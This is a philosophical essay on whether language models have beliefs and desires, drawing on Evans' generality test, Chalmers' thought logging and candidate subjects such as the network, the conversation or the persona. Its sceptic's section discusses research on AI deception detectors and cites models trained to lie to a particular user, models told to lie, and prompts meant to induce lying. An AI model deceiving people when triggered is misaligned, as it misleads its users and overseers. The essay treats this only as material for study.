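One reason to count goals set by a prompt as desires is a principle that Chalmers regards as part of what belief and desire are. Roughly, a system desires something when it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. A strong model does this when a prompt says that missing a case is 19 times as bad as screening a healthy patient. People also take on goals at others' request. A nurse whose hospital is worried about missed cases may order more tests while that is the policy.

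The bets are less convincing. The prompts asked whether the model would *recommend* accepting the bet, and an adviser can recommend a bet without wanting any points. The adviser can treat the stakes as further information and infer that the bet is a good one. The imaginary being that watches the sky and wants nothing could reason the same way. A good answer may therefore be evidence that the model can draw inferences, but not that it has desires.

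Smolin and Wilder's second formula also looks rather like a thermostat with a dial. It compares a reading, *z*, with a setting, τ, and the same short rule covers all 12 decisions that specify the stakes. A strong model does much more than a thermostat, because it has to work out the setting from a description in words, but the goals still differ only in how bad each kind of mistake is.

Evans' examples vary more, since a person may keep poison away from their family or feed it to them. Werewolf would allow a similar comparison. A villager who thinks Jamie is a werewolf will vote to eliminate Jamie, while another werewolf who knows this will defend Jamie and accuse someone else. Smolin and Wilder always gave the model a non-werewolf's viewpoint, but their transcripts came from games between leading models, so researchers could use them to study both roles.

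A chatbot may have only one desire, to do what the prompt asks, but what matters for Evans' test is that its immediate goals differ and that the information contributes differently to each. Similarly, a butler who wants only to please his employer can use the belief that the soup is poisonous to decide to throw it away, or to serve it to a guest whom his employer wants dead. Models may even do better than rats here. A thirsty rat has to taste a solution before it will adjust its lever pressing, but a strong model can use its information for a goal that it first meets in the prompt. Goals given in a prompt therefore seem to be enough for the part of the test about action, even if they lack other features of human desires, such as persisting when nobody asks for anything.

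### The network, the conversation or the persona

If the facts come from training and the goals from a conversation, it is unclear what the subject is that has both. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, discuss several possibilities:

- The *model* is the trained network that all its conversations share.
- A *physical instance* is a piece of hardware that runs the network.
- A *virtual instance* is the network as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware.
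- A *thread* is a conversation that may pass from one network to another.
- A *persona* is a character that the network produces, such as a helpful assistant.

The same network behaves so differently in different conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires predicts it well. The hardware is also a poor candidate for what holds the beliefs and desires, because one chip may process many conversations at once and a single conversation may move between data centres. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we are talking to something tied to a conversation's thread, which has "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Beckmann and Butlin think the virtual instance is a stronger candidate, as are two persona-based candidates of their own.

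The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything in a conversation lasts long enough to be a subject. He thinks little more than the transcript connects one step of a model's processing to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network saves results from processing each earlier piece of text and draws on them later. In one version of Llama, the 101st step uses 64,000 such connections (8 × 80 × 100). The steps are therefore closely connected, but close connections are not sufficient for having beliefs.

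Smolin and Wilder had two models write out their reasoning five separate times for each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. So a conversation in which the model has reasoned its way to suspecting Jamie differs from one in which it has not, though both use the same network. But answers given after one piece of reasoning helped to predict decisions made after another. The apparent belief therefore seems to belong partly to the network and partly to the conversation.

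Evans' test requires the projects to belong to the same subject. A network's information about kidney disease may help a doctor in one conversation and a novelist in another. If each conversation is a separate subject, the network is like a medical textbook that serves many readers, and nobody thinks that a textbook has beliefs. It is therefore better to ask how the information would be used if the goals changed within one conversation. Users often change them, for example by asking for a cake recipe, then for code to control an oven, then for a story about a baker who burns everything.

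Personas complicate this further. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that networks first learn to simulate many characters, and that later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the character GPT-4o was playing may have changed its mind about the shape of the Earth while the network's information stayed the same. In a new conversation, the character would presumably believe the Earth is round again. A novelist can likewise use a single belief about poison to write both a murderer who knows about it and a victim who does not. But the novelist also wants to write a good book, and it is much less clear that a network wants anything apart from what its characters want.

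### A log of thoughts

Chalmers hopes researchers will eventually be able to read a model's attitudes from its internal workings. He calls this "thought logging". For a chess-playing system, the log might list the goal of winning, an 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself.

The log would include what Chalmers calls generalised propositional attitudes, which do not require a mind. A thermostat, for example, may not have beliefs, but it represents the temperature and has a goal. Engineers can therefore make progress without first deciding whether a model has a mind. But like Chomsky's "cognize", the term covers both beliefs and much simpler states, so we would still have to ask which of the logged states work like beliefs. What Chalmers calls "reason logging" would be more useful here because it would also record how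 some attitudes lead to others. With a complete reason log, we could look up what a model's information about cakes had combined with.

Current methods are far from showing whether a language model's factual states serve many projects. In one experiment that Chalmers describes, researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello and found that its internal activity recorded which squares had black or white pieces. When they changed the record for one square, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. This is good evidence that the record guides the network's play, but the network only plays Othello, so the experiment can't show whether the record would serve other projects.

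*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that researchers cannot identify beliefs, desires and intentions from internal evidence alone and must also study behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, likewise ask separately whether models represent the world and whether they are disposed to act. Evans' test requires the same state both to represent the world and to dispose the model to act.

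### The sceptic's case

A sceptic can argue that this question may have no definite answer. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) met this problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, where they asked how to tell whether a model is deceiving someone. To label a statement as deceptive, we need to know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. They think this is difficult to find out at best, and that for current models there may be no fact of the matter.

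We usually infer what animals believe by assuming we know what they want. If a hungry rat presses a lever that has produced food, it probably wants food. We can assume less about a chatbot's desires, and most of its other actions are also talk. If it says that the Earth is flat, it might believe this and want to be honest, believe that the Earth is round and want to please the user, or have no relevant belief and be continuing a story. Similarly, a weak model that is reluctant to bet might have a low degree of belief or might dislike risk.

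Smith and colleagues give examples of behaviour that looks more intelligent than it probably is. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has probably learned a reflex, like an opossum that plays dead when threatened. A model told to play a liar may only be following instructions. A prompt designed to make a model lie may instead change what the model takes to be true, so its answer is honest.

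This is a strong case against inferring beliefs from a few conversations, but a weaker one against inferring them from a large set of varied tests, which Smith and colleagues themselves recommend. A poker player will stop bluffing if the opponent has seen the cards, because the bluff depended on what the opponent believed, whereas a reflex would continue regardless. By changing a model's goals and information one at a time, researchers can rule out many of the combinations of belief and desire that would explain a single answer.

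Researchers could never rule out a perfect actor through behavioural tests, since it would give the same answers as a believer. But an actor that used a fact correctly for every goal it was given would also pass the part of Evans' test about action, and the sceptic would have to say what else belief requires. The actor and the believer might still differ internally. To investigate this, researchers could train a model on a new fact and then, in one conversation, ask it to use the fact to help someone, to mislead them and to work out something unrelated. They could then alter the state that seems to store the fact and see whether all three answers change. None of the experiments described here does all of this.
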